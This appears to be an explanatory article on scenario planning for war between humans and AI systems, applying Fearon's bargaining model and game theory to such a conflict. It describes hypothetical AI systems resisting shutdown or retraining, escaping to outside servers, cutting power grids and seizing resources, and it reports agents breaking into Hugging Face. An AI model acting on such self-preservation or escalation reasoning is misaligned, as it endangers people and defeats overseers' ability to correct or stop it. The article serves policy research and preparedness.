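# Scenario planning for severe conflict between humans and advanced AI systems

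## What is scenario planning, and what counts as severe conflict with AI?

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for events that nobody can forecast with confidence. Planners write several detailed accounts of how the future might unfold, then ask whether their present plans would work in each one. American military analysts developed the method during the Cold War, the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell took it up around 1970, and researchers now apply it to advanced AI. Their most extreme scenarios include a war in which AI systems are themselves one of the sides. No such war has happened, so researchers have no past cases to help them estimate how likely one is or how it would go.

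### Scenarios, forecasts, threat models and contingency plans

Futurists of every school use scenarios in some form, but *Defining scenario* (2018) records considerable confusion among scholars about how to define the term. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* offers an older and more usable definition: an attempt to describe, in some detail, a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to the situation the analyst has in mind. It also states firmly that a scenario is not a predictive device. Recent AI work takes the same view; the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, calls its own AI scenarios "not predictive".

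Three other kinds of document are easy to confuse with a scenario. The table compares all four using one invented event, in which AI systems black out a region to prevent their own shutdown.

| Document | What it contains | The invented event |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A probability or a date | "There is a 2 per cent chance of this before 2035." |
| Scenario | A coherent account of how events could unfold | A freight company's AI agents spread to rented servers after learning that the company will replace them. The government orders the servers shut down, the agents cut the region's power, and ministers disagree about whether to negotiate. |
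| Threat model | Who or what could attack, why, with which abilities and against which weak points | The adversary is a group of AI agents that wants to stay in operation and has access to grid software. The weak point is a grid operator that lets outside software issue commands. |
| Contingency plan | A decision made in advance about who will do what, and with what authority | If a blackout follows a refused shutdown, the energy minister may order manual operation of the grid, and one named official handles all contact with the agents. |

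A forecast on its own gives a decision-maker little to act on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a 20 per cent chance of some event does not show an official whether a given policy would change that chance. Language models mostly drafted this RAND report, and human researchers directed and checked it. It compares AI with a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for even though they disagree about the odds.

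Contingency plans can be far more detailed than the example above. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for how a government might run its own advanced AI programme, recommends crisis plans as detailed as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the United States' general plan for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003.

### Herman Kahn and the war nobody had fought

That comparison with nuclear planning goes back to the method's origins. Herman Kahn, a civilian, joined the RAND Corporation in 1947, when it was the research arm of the US Air Force. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* recounts that RAND's analysts had to plan for a kind of war nobody had ever fought, so the work fell more to mathematicians and theorists than to generals. Scenarios partly made up for the missing experience. The Hudson Institute, which Kahn co-founded after leaving RAND, says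 scenarios can serve as artificial "case histories" where real ones are scarce. They also force analysts to work through details they could skip in an abstract discussion.

Kahn wanted to know how a nuclear war might start, how it might end, and what a government could do for the survivors. According to RUSI's *Thinking the Unthinkable*, he reasoned that planning for the days and months after an attack might save tens of millions of people even if tens of millions died. Many readers of his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* objected that nobody should have written it. Kahn (1962), in *In Defense of Thinking*, replied that such a war might be immoral, insane or highly unlikely and still be possible, and that nobody asks a surgeon to dwell on the patient's family during an operation. He also warned against the opposite mistake of assuming that the worst is inevitable. People who assume this neglect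 preparations because they seem useless, and come under pressure to strike first or concede too much.

### Pierre Wack and the failure of forecasts

Pierre Wack, the economist who ran the business environment division of Shell's planning department from 1971 to 1981, had plenty of forecasts, and they were usually fairly good. Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that this made them dangerous. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they do well in calm years and fail at the major shifts, when a company most needs warning. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

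Wack's team knew Kahn's approach and tried it first in France. They combined the possible answers to two open questions, how much natural gas there would be and whether France would liberalise its oil market, to get four scenarios. Managers could not use these scenarios because they only restated uncertainties the managers already knew about. The team made progress when it began to separate what was still uncertain from what earlier events had already settled. In Wack's example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, anyone can predict that an extraordinary flood will reach the cities downstream within days.

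For oil, this meant studying each producing country separately. The team found that no country had both ample reserves and ample use for the revenue from pumping them, so producers would eventually hold back output and raise prices. In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top management one set of scenarios built around a supply disruption and another in which oil stayed plentiful. One of the scenarios with plentiful oil required three extremely unlikely conditions at once: large discoveries in every oil province, governments willing to drain their own reserves for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident that required spare capacity.

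The planners had tentatively dated the disruption to 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. Even so, Wack found in the months after the presentations that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He concluded that a good document was not enough and that the planners had to change how managers saw the world. His article is a retired planner's account of his own department, and one well-timed success is weak evidence for a method. The one-third figure is more credible than the success story because it counts against him.

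### Deep uncertainty

Kahn and Wack were both working under what policy analysts now call deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes of RAND took the phrase from the economist Kenneth Arrow and defined it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the system works, how probable the various outcomes are, or how to value those outcomes. A fire chief faces milder uncertainty because she has seen many fires, recognises the type within seconds and picks a response that has worked before.

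War between humans and AI systems meets all three parts of the definition. Accounts of its causes, for example, differ. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, analyses such a war as a failure of bargaining between two rivals who would both do better under a settlement. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a path to human extinction in which machines crowd people out through ordinary commerce, without anyone intending to kill them. A planner who accepts the bargaining account will prepare for negotiation, which would do nothing to prevent extinction through commerce.

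The probabilities are no more certain. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Prediction markets put general AI in the 2030s, and some heads of leading laboratories expect it within one to four years. People with similar training still disagree about the same data. Knowing when general AI will arrive would also leave open how likely war would be afterwards.

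Goldstein suggests that giving AI systems citizenship or territory might help keep the peace. People would regard that as a fair settlement or a defeat depending on their values.

Under these conditions, planning cannot simply follow the single most likely forecast, as *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out. RAND's alternative is to look for strategies that do reasonably well across many plausible futures and that officials can revise as they learn more. Such a strategy may be second-best in whichever future arrives, but it does not depend on predicting that future correctly.

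### AGI, misalignment and loss of control

An AI system would have to be considerably more capable than a chatbot to fight a war. Such systems are usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields, and they add that other definitions lead to very different forecasts. Goldstein focuses on AGI that has goals that conflict with human goals, can anticipate what others will do and plan around it, and has roughly human-level power. He excludes much weaker systems because they pose little risk, and vastly stronger ones because a contest with them would not be a war in any useful sense, just as a person who steps on an anthill is not waging war on it.

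Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. It can arise because developers do not write goals into a modern AI system directly, but train it by rewarding some behaviour. The reward may fail to capture what they wanted, or the system may learn a goal that fits their intentions in training but not elsewhere. An early and crude case was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was supposed to be sociable but soon began posting racist messages.

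Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. Misalignment does not guarantee it, since a system with the wrong goals may still obey an order to shut down. Loss of control is also not the same as war, because a program that nobody can switch off might only waste electricity.

### What counts as severe conflict

Goldstein uses "war" broadly, for any "large-scale, violent, sustained conflict, fought for the sake of achieving some goal". Severe human-AI conflict is such a conflict in which AI systems pursue their own goals against human states or populations. This definition excludes a single break-in by an AI agent, which is not large-scale; a campaign of online persuasion, which is not violent; and one devastating strike that meets no resistance, which is not sustained even if it kills many people.

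The requirement that the AI systems have goals of their own matters most, because it separates this conflict from several other disasters that involve AI. Critch and Tsimerman sort catastrophes by whether states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself or no one intended to kill. In one of their stories, governments program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically whenever a rival crosses a border, and the exchanges escalate until almost everyone is dead. Machines do nearly all the fighting, but the war is between states, over the states' own quarrels. If a small group uses AI assistants to carry out a massacre, that is misuse, because the hostile purpose belongs to the people.

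Accidents involve no hostile purpose, but they can start a war. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reproduce a scenario in which an AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones, after which the United States and China both mobilise. They put the damage at about $5.5 trillion by averaging two estimates for a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. This is a sensible proxy because the scenario involves the same two countries.

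The hardest line to draw is between war and a peaceful loss of human influence, in which people gradually cede the economy and politics to machines. In Critch and Tsimerman's version, robots become the main producers, consumers and voters, farmland gives way to solar panels, and most people eventually starve. Some rebel before the end, and the machines kill them. Critch and Tsimerman class the whole scenario as unintentional. A planner would have reason to treat the rebellion as a possible war and the years before it as something else, because different measures might help in each.

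Mixed cases also cause problems. Critch and Tsimerman place each scenario in the first category that fits, and AI's own intent comes last on their list. They would therefore classify a war in which a government and an AI system fought side by side, each for its own ends, as a war by a state. This keeps the classification simple, but another government that planned only from the label could overlook the AI system as a second opponent.

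### Who the AI side could be

The "AI" in "war with AI" could be one system or many. Goldstein's possibilities include a single superintelligent system acting alone, a swarm of identical, less powerful copies acting together, and a coalition of different systems organised as something like a union, a corporation or a government. Because he excludes vastly stronger systems, the single superintelligent system fits his account only if people can still inflict serious losses on it by fighting.

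A coalition would have to learn to act collectively, and Goldstein sketches how. AI workers might begin with strikes against the companies that use them, then pool resources for research that benefits them all, adopt voting rules, and set up police forces for mutual protection. If those forces grew strong enough to resist a small state and to collect taxes, the coalition would be close to a state itself. A very large corporation that AI systems ran in their own interest could also become close to a state.

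This organisation is not strictly necessary. Most wars today are civil wars, and Goldstein thinks AI systems living under human governments, with few rights, could start one. Scattered groups might wage a guerrilla campaign with little coordination. He worries most about countries with weak political institutions, where a successful revolt could create an AI state that later fought other states.

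Goldstein holds that the structure of the AI side matters less than its strategic situation. That may be right for explaining why a war begins, but it is less convincing for planning, because a government that wants a ceasefire needs someone who can order one, and scattered groups may have nobody who can. Kahn's planners could at least assume that the enemy was a state with a leadership.

Governments and AI laboratories have more immediate reasons to prepare for related crises. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Britain's official risk register treats AI as a chronic problem, so a 2026 review of the country's 23 emergency-response capabilities is the only current way to prepare for a sudden one. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an August report by the evaluation group METR.

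## Why might a conflict between humans and AI turn into war?

Humans and AI systems could want incompatible things for decades without fighting. Most conflicts never become wars, because war kills people, wrecks infrastructure and uses up resources that both sides wanted. Goldstein argues that if a war between humans and AI systems would destroy part of what they were fighting over, some division of the whole should leave each side better off than fighting. An explanation of such a war therefore has to cover why the two sides failed to settle, as well as why their goals conflicted.

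### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist Fearon (1995), put this puzzle at the centre of the study of war between states. Goldstein applies Fearon's model to humans and AI.

Suppose the two sides are dividing something valuable, such as the world's computing power, and call the whole of it 1. If they fight, the AI side wins everything with probability p, and otherwise the humans win everything. Whoever wins, the AI side loses a from the fighting itself and the humans lose h, both measured as shares of the whole. On average, war is then worth p − a to the AI side and 1 − p − h to the humans. The AI side will prefer any settlement that gives it more than p − a. The humans will prefer any settlement that gives the AI side less than p + h, because that leaves them more than 1 − p − h. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement that gives the AI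 side a share between p − a and p + h to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and its width is a + h, the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

Take p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1 each. War is worth 0.5 to the AI side and 0.3 to the humans, so any AI share between 0.5 and 0.7 suits both. At 0.6, for instance, each side gets 0.1 more than it could expect from fighting. (Goldstein's paper treats the costs as one fraction of the resources and misprints the upper end of the range, so Fearon's version is the safer one to use.)

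In the model, a side that expects to gain from war will not necessarily fight, contrary to a common assumption. AI systems own nothing at present, so in this example they would prefer a war worth 0.5 to the status quo. They therefore have a reason to demand a new settlement and can credibly threaten war to get it. But neither side has a reason to fight yet, because the humans would do better to concede 0.55 than to go to war.

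Fearon's result requires that both sides recognise that there is a true probability of victory, that neither enjoys gambling, and that they can divide whatever is in dispute. He concludes that rational opponents fight mainly because they hide what they know about their own strength or resolve, or because they cannot make binding promises. Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually severe between humans and AI.

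### Disagreement about who would win

In the example, both sides put the AI side's chance of winning at 0.6. Suppose instead that the AI side puts it at 0.8 and the humans put it at 0.4. The AI side expects 0.7 from fighting, so it will not accept less. The humans expect 0.5 from fighting, so they will offer at most 0.5. No deal is acceptable to both sides, although at least one of them must be wrong about the odds.

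A smaller disagreement can still leave room for a deal. If the AI side put its chance of winning at 0.65 and the humans put it at 0.5, both would prefer any AI share between 0.55 and 0.6 to war. The range disappears only when the gap between the two estimates exceeds the two sides' combined losses from war, which are 0.2 here.

Two sides that disagree about how a war would go could in principle compare their evidence, but Fearon argues that each knows things the other does not and has reasons to conceal or distort them. In his example, the war between Russia and Japan in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much their own army had improved. They could not use this knowledge to get a better deal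 because the Russians had no reason to believe mere claims, and proof would have given away the war plan. An AI could face the same difficulty, since proving that it could disable a government network would show the government which weakness to repair.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect large errors in estimating who would win. Test scores are the usual measure of AI ability, but nobody can convert them into chances of victory, and AI systems often behave differently outside the conditions in which developers tested them. Developers also know little about how a system will pursue its goals. Armies usually know something about their opponents from earlier wars, but there have been no wars against AI. Such a war might depend on control of data and networks, and the AI side might make decisions far faster than any general. Biological and chemical weapons might work only against humans.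 Uncertainty about AI abilities also makes bluffs harder to detect.

Both sides could be equally unsure and still settle on the same estimate, so uncertainty alone doesn't make them disagree. Goldstein accepts this and adds two reasons they might disagree. AI systems may draw conclusions from evidence quite differently from people, and many people may refuse to take AI systems seriously as opponents. A minister who thinks the AI side has no chance of winning will offer it at most 0.1, which is what she saves by avoiding the war.

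Those two additions fit badly with Goldstein's claim that war could break out even if both sides played their best strategies. By Fearon's strict standard, two rational parties with the same information reach the same estimate, so overconfidence and peculiar reasoning both count as failures of rationality. This weakens the claim about ideal players more than the prediction. Fearon thinks that limited reasoning may cause more disagreements about strength than hidden information does. He knew of no clear case in which leaders concluded from an enemy's firmness in a crisis that the enemy was militarily stronger than they had thought.

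### Preventive war

Two sides that agree about their odds of winning may still fight if they expect those odds to change. Suppose the AI side would win a war with probability 0.5 today and 0.8 in a few years, and that fighting at either time would lose each side 0.1 of the value at stake. If the humans fight now, they can expect 0.4. If they wait, the AI side could expect 0.7 from fighting, so a later settlement would leave the humans with at most 0.3, and perhaps as little as 0.1. The AI side could promise to keep to an equal split forever, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger. The humans therefore have a motive to attack while the two sides are still evenly matched, and an AI side that foresaw this would have a motive to attack first.

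Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. In this example, the humans could therefore go to war even if they never expected the AI side to attack them.

The calculation assumes that early concessions cannot compensate the humans for what they will lose. In principle, the AI side could offer them a larger share while it is still weak. Fearon shows that the most a rising side can offer is everything until the shift in power comes. Suppose the time before the shift accounts for a tenth of all the value the humans see in the future. They would get all of that tenth and 0.3 of the remainder, for a total of 0.37, which is still less than the 0.4 they expect from fighting. If the early period accounted for a fifth of the value, the total would be 0.44, and peace would be better for them than fighting.

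Fearon's full model repeats the bargaining over endless rounds and assumes that the rising side later takes as much as it can get. The humans then attack if δp₂ − p₁ > h(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the AI side's chances of winning before and after the shift, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the humans give to each round relative to the one before. The term h is now a one-time loss from war, measured against the value of one round. The humans have a stronger motive to attack when the shift is larger, the loss from war is smaller, or they give more weight to the future.

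Compensating humans for keeping the peace would be especially hard for AI. AI systems own nothing under present law, so humans already receive the largest concession a weak AI side could make. Only a long wait before the shift in power could make peace worth more to humans. The AI side could also remove the motive for an attack by giving up some of its future strength, a possibility Fearon raises for states. Goldstein's proposal to cap AI capabilities follows the same logic.

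Goldstein expects the shift to be large for three reasons. Developers have found that AI models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and they have commercial reasons to keep adding both. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AI systems also help to build their successors, which could make each improvement come faster than the last. All three reasons concern general ability, and Goldstein says that nobody can convert test scores into odds of victory. Both sides might therefore foresee the direction of the shift but not whether p would reach 0.6 or 0.9. If p reached 0.6, a later settlement would leave the humans in the example with between 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.4 or more would be at least as good for them as fighting now. If p reached 0.9, a settlement would leave them with 0.2 at most, so their motive to attack would be much stronger.

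The historical evidence for preventive war is also mixed. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and the view of some scholars that Germany fought in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger. Fearon is more cautious about the German case. German leaders feared Russia's growth, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks the preventive motive made them more willing to risk war but did not cause it by itself.

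Sometimes a settlement would shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use the advantage to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in two likely disputes with AI. An AI system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, while humans who let AI systems improve themselves face a stronger opponent. He says the dispute over self-improvement has no obvious compromise.

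That conclusion may be too strong. According to Fearon, a dispute over a source of power leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer would cause a sudden jump in one side's chances of winning. If the parties can trade power in small steps, they can adjust the rest of the deal as they go. Limited rights to self-improvement might allow this if each step brought only a small gain in ability. It would be harder with an off-switch that either works or does not.

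### Reasons to strike first

The advantage of attacking first can also rule out a settlement. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce, and neither would survive a betrayal to learn from it.

The model above can include this problem if p depends on who attacks first. Suppose the AI side wins with probability 0.7 when it strikes first and 0.4 when the humans do, and war costs each side 0.1. The AI side will hold back only if the settlement gives it at least 0.6, and the humans only if they keep at least 0.5. Those demands add up to 1.1, which is more than there is to divide, so any settlement gives at least one side a reason to attack. This happens whenever the advantage of going first, 0.3 here, exceeds the combined cost of war.

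Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law would push humans and AI systems into this kind of conflict. In their account, a company that owns an AI system may delete or retrain it at will. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company has good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The system cannot pursue its goals after deletion, so it has a reason to resist, and the police and the government would probably side with the owner. An AI system that expects this has a reason to act against people in general, not only its owner.

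Salib and Goldstein then reduce the situation to a game with two moves. "Attack" covers anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including an ordinary shutdown of an AI by humans. "Ignore" means leaving the other side alone. They assume that attackers will try to disable their opponent permanently, because a damaged opponent could recover and retaliate. The payoffs they assign to these moves are illustrative.

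| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the humans attack, the AI side gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans ignore it, the AI side gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI side does better by attacking in either case, and the same is true for the humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

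Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it depends on four assumptions: a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, attacks use up or destroy resources, attacking is better than having to defend, and a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack. A different order would produce a different game. If a one-sided attack were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would do better by leaving a peaceful opponent alone, and peace could last. If mutual war left each side with less than nothing, each would prefer to give way to an attacker, as in the game of chicken.

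Salib and Goldstein acknowledge these alternatives. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape. That makes it a demanding test for a proposed law, but it isn't evidence that humans and AI systems would be playing it.

The game also leaves out bargaining, which Fearon's model puts at the centre. Salib and Goldstein defend the omission by pointing out that no court could enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, since a successful breach would leave nobody to sue. (They want AI systems to have the right to make ordinary contracts, so that continuing trade would make peace more valuable.)

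Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. Even European leaders in 1914, who believed strongly in attacking first, had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. This is less reassuring for a recently built AI system, which would have no such history of peace with the people around it.

### Limits on a war that has started

Goldstein's third cause of war, missing focal points, affects how far a war spreads more than whether it starts. A focal point is a choice that people make because each expects the others to make it too. For example, if several people must each write down a positive number without talking, and win a prize only if they all match, most write 1. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued that enemies limit their wars in the same way. They stop at a coastline or avoid nuclear weapons because these limits are conspicuous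 and each side expects the other to notice them. In the Korean War, for example, China and the United States fought each other without trying to conquer each other's territory.

Goldstein models the choice as another game. Two sides that both limit the war get 0.4 each, and two that both wage total war get 0.1 each. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by copying the other. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more likely than not to hold back too.

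The expectation that an enemy will respond in kind usually rests on features both sides share, because such a response requires an equivalent act. A state spares enemy civilians partly because the enemy could kill its own. AI systems might have no civilians, since any of them could join the fighting, and they might have no prisoners to exchange. They might have no borders either, and the data centres they run on may stand inside human cities, where an attack on the machines would also kill residents. Distance, which makes it harder for a human army to control remote territory, might offer little protection. The distinction between conventional, biological and nuclear weapons might also mean little to an opponent that cannot fall ill.

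Fearon thinks that two states facing a game of this form should be able to solve it by talking. As Goldstein points out, talking helps less when the parties have nothing comparable to trade, but he may overstate how little humans and AI systems would have. AI systems depend on data centres and power stations, which humans could agree to spare if the AI systems spared their cities. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea that each side publish a list of how it would retaliate for each attack. Here, such a list might match each city with a particular computing cluster. The two sides would have no customary limits of this kind, so they would have to invent them, preferably before the fighting began.

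A lack of limits could make war less likely by changing the bargaining, an effect Goldstein does not discuss, though any war that did happen would be much worse. If both sides expect a total war, they expect higher costs, which widen the bargaining range. For example, if the AI's chance of winning is p = 0.6 and war has a cost of 0.3 for each side, both sides would do better with any AI share from 0.3 to 0.9 than by fighting.

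### Where the model breaks down

The model is of little use if one side is overwhelmingly stronger. Suppose the AI side would win a war with probability 0.99 and lose the equivalent of 0.01 of the stakes by fighting. It would accept no less than 0.98 of the stakes, leaving humans at most 0.02. The model still gives a bargaining range, but the weaker side is in effect negotiating its surrender.

Goldstein avoids this case by confining his argument to AI systems of roughly human-level power, which he regards as a wide middle range. A commenter on the introduction he posted online disagreed that the range is wide. If it is narrow, AI systems might pass through it quickly, and planners would have little time in which his analysis applied. The commenter still valued the paper for showing that the usual restraints on war might fail even if AI systems had no overwhelming advantage.

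Salib and Goldstein argue that even AI systems that were better than people at every task might gain from trading with them. An AI system with too few chips could pay people to maintain its servers and keep the chips for the work it valued most. This incentive to trade disappears if the scarce resource is one that people also need. An AI system short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

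Another reader objected that neither humans nor AI systems would be a single party. Goldstein replied that war requires only that one AI system, or several acting together, gain enough power to compete with human states. Salib and Goldstein add that copies of a single system might in effect act as one decision-maker if they shared the same goals and could coordinate.

Neither answer deals with divisions among humans. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that a company keeps the benefit of shutting down a misaligned system, while anyone who might help it shares the risk of retaliation. So the company could choose an attack that humanity as a whole would reject. Goldstein also suggests that a politician might start a war with AI systems to distract voters from lost jobs, much as some scholars think Argentina's rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 to distract from troubles at home. Fearon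 deliberately leaves such cases out of his model, though he considers them very important in practice.

A third reader doubted that an AI system would be open to negotiation, and compared it to a hurricane or an asteroid. Goldstein's definition of AGI excludes such systems, but a system that does not meet the definition could still be dangerous. If it pursued a fixed task and ignored every offer, a government could not bargain with it and would have to treat it more like a natural disaster.

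The two sides might also be unable to divide what they want. Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI system that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. Such a system could be partly satisfied, since it would find more primes with half the world's computers than with a quarter of them. But suppose a system's goal required at least 0.9 of all resources. If it had a 0.6 chance of winning a war and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, humans would offer it at most 0.7. That share would be worthless to the system, so it would prefer to gamble on war. Fearon thinks few human leaders have liked gambles of that kind, but an AI system might not be as cautious.

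Fearon doubts that disputes between states are ever truly indivisible. States can add payments or take turns, and he notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate building contracts. Powell (2006) goes further, arguing that a bargaining range exists even when the parties cannot divide the issue. They could, for example, hold a lottery over who controls the off-switch. The loser would still have to accept the result, so the problem of binding promises remains.

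### What a scenario builder has to decide

Anyone writing a scenario of war between humans and AI has to give each variable in the model at least a rough value.

| Variable | What the writer has to decide | What makes the outcome worse |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of p | What each side believes about its chances, and on what evidence | The estimates differ by more than the total cost of war |
| Costs, a and h | What each side would lose even in victory | War becomes cheaper for either side |
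| Future changes in p | How large the shift is, and how soon it comes | The shift is large and close |
| First-strike advantage | How far the odds depend on who attacks first | The advantage exceeds the total cost of war |
| Enforcement | Who could hold the stronger side to a promise | Nobody could |
| Divisibility | Whether part of what each side wants is worth having | Only all or nearly all of it has any value |
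| Decision-makers | Who can order an attack or a ceasefire, and who bears the losses | Those who gain from an attack escape its costs |
| Shared limits | Which places, targets or weapons both sides would leave alone | The sides recognise no common limits, so a war spreads further |

A single event can change several variables at once, sometimes in opposite directions. Suppose a government institute publishes a reliable measure of how AI systems would perform in a conflict. The two sides' estimates of who would win move closer together, which removes one cause of war. But if the measure shows the AI side's chances rising from 0.5 to 0.8 within three years, it gives the humans a motive for preventive war that they did not have while the trend was unclear.

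## How is a scenario of human-AI conflict built?

Even with only two possible values each, those eight variables would combine into 256 scenarios. That is too many for a minister to read, so planners need a way to choose a few, and the method they use affects which conflicts they consider. They can combine the two uncertainties that seem most important, cover every combination of a slightly longer list, start from an outcome and work backwards, or write one detailed story from the present onwards.

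### Crossing two uncertainties

Planners who use a two-by-two grid begin with a decision they have to make. They list the uncertainties that affect it, pick the two most important ones that they cannot settle in advance, and choose two contrasting values for each. They then write a story for each of the four combinations.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to set up a permanent office to negotiate with AI systems. Its planners might ask whether those systems have a common leadership and how quickly their power grows.

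| | Power grows within months | Power grows over years |
|---|---|---|
| **Common leadership** | The office has someone to talk to but very little time. | The office can make small agreements first and see whether the AI side keeps them. |
| **No common leadership** | The office cannot reach every group before the balance of power changes. | The office can make separate agreements with separate groups, though some may refuse. |

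This grid already helps with the decision, because an office the government founded during a fast-moving crisis would come too late. Four stories are also few enough to remember and argue about in a meeting.

The method's weakness is that it holds everything else fixed, usually without anyone noticing. In all four stories, officials know that their opponent is a group of AI systems. If they wrongly blamed a foreign state for the attacks, the office would have nothing to do, and nobody using this grid would think of that possibility. The two uncertainties may also be connected. If fast growth usually lets one system absorb its rivals, a scattered AI side whose power grows within months would be rare, but it still takes up a quarter of the grid.

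Sometimes writers draw the axes only after they have finished the scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations built the five scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* from nine variables, then arranged them on a chart by the speed of AI progress and by how far a few developers dominate. In one of them, The Plateau, progress slows because developers run short of data. The think tank admits that it did not define the two axes precisely and placed each scenario only approximately. Readers can use the chart as a rough guide, but its empty areas do not represent futures that the think tank ruled out.

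### Sampling every combination

In August 2026, Isaak Mengesha of the University of Oxford and four colleagues published *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, which uses more axes and fixes them before anyone writes a scenario. They first chose four classes of threat that researchers consider especially serious, preferring those with a clear trigger or tangible harm. They then gave each class three axes with two possible values apiece.

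| Threat class | The three axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do few or many actors have the capability? Is the harm tangible or intangible? Have AI systems begun to improve themselves repeatedly? |
| Concentration of power | Does anyone intend the outcome? Does the actor have the authority to use the capability for this purpose? Does a human approve the decisive action, or does the AI system act alone? |
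| AI and biology | Does anyone intend the outcome? Does the actor have the authority? Do few or many actors have the capability? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does anyone intend the outcome? Do few or many actors have the capability? Does a human approve the decisive action? |

Three axes with two values each give eight combinations per class, or 32 in all. The paper reports 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another, so some combinations may have no scenario. Where several scenarios fitted one combination, the team preferred the more severe.

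Mengesha and colleagues chose the scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, and they cite two cases as warnings. Britain ranked an influenza pandemic as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, and its preparations did not account for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials derived from those scenarios. Planners who commit to the axes in advance cannot fill a scenario library with variations on their current worries.

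Scenario builders can still introduce bias through their choice of axes, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. The team compared its library with five possible worlds that the British government had described for 2030. Every scenario could happen in at least two of them, but the library as a whole fitted a world of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress. The speed of progress was not one of the axes, so sampling every combination did not balance the library between fast and slow worlds. The team also gives all its scenarios equal weight, regardless of how likely each one is.

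The library covers only part of what a planner concerned with war needs. Loss of control is the closest of the four classes to war, but four of its eight cells involve intangible harm rather than violence, so at most four could become a severe conflict. The axes also don't record whether the AI systems share a leadership that could negotiate, or whether people recognise who is attacking them.

A longer list of axes would capture more of this but produce many more combinations. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 variables that could change major decisions about AI, such as where to invest or whether to sign a treaty. It cut them to nine by removing those that were mainly causes or consequences of others. For instance, it dropped public backlash against AI because a backlash would matter mostly by making a treaty more likely. It gave most of the nine a threshold that outsiders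 could check. A "clear front-runner", for example, is a developer at least one year ahead of its competitors.

Nine variables with two values each give 512 combinations. The team looked at pairs and triplets of values instead of examining every combination. It discarded any pairs or triplets it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped what remained into about ten typical scenarios.

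Much of the judgement in this method lies in choosing which worlds to discard, the step readers are least likely to examine. The team left out worlds in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse. It considered misuse more relevant to policy, though it did not think such worlds unlikely. It also ruled out any world with no treaty, a clear front-runner, and a leading American developer less than a year ahead of its Chinese counterpart. The last two conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American. But a Chinese developer two years ahead of everyone would satisfy both, so, read literally, the rule also removed the future in which China has a commanding lead.

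### Working backwards from an outcome

Grids and libraries show how situations differ, but not how the world would get into any of them. Backcasting starts from a specified outcome and works back to the steps that would have to come before it.

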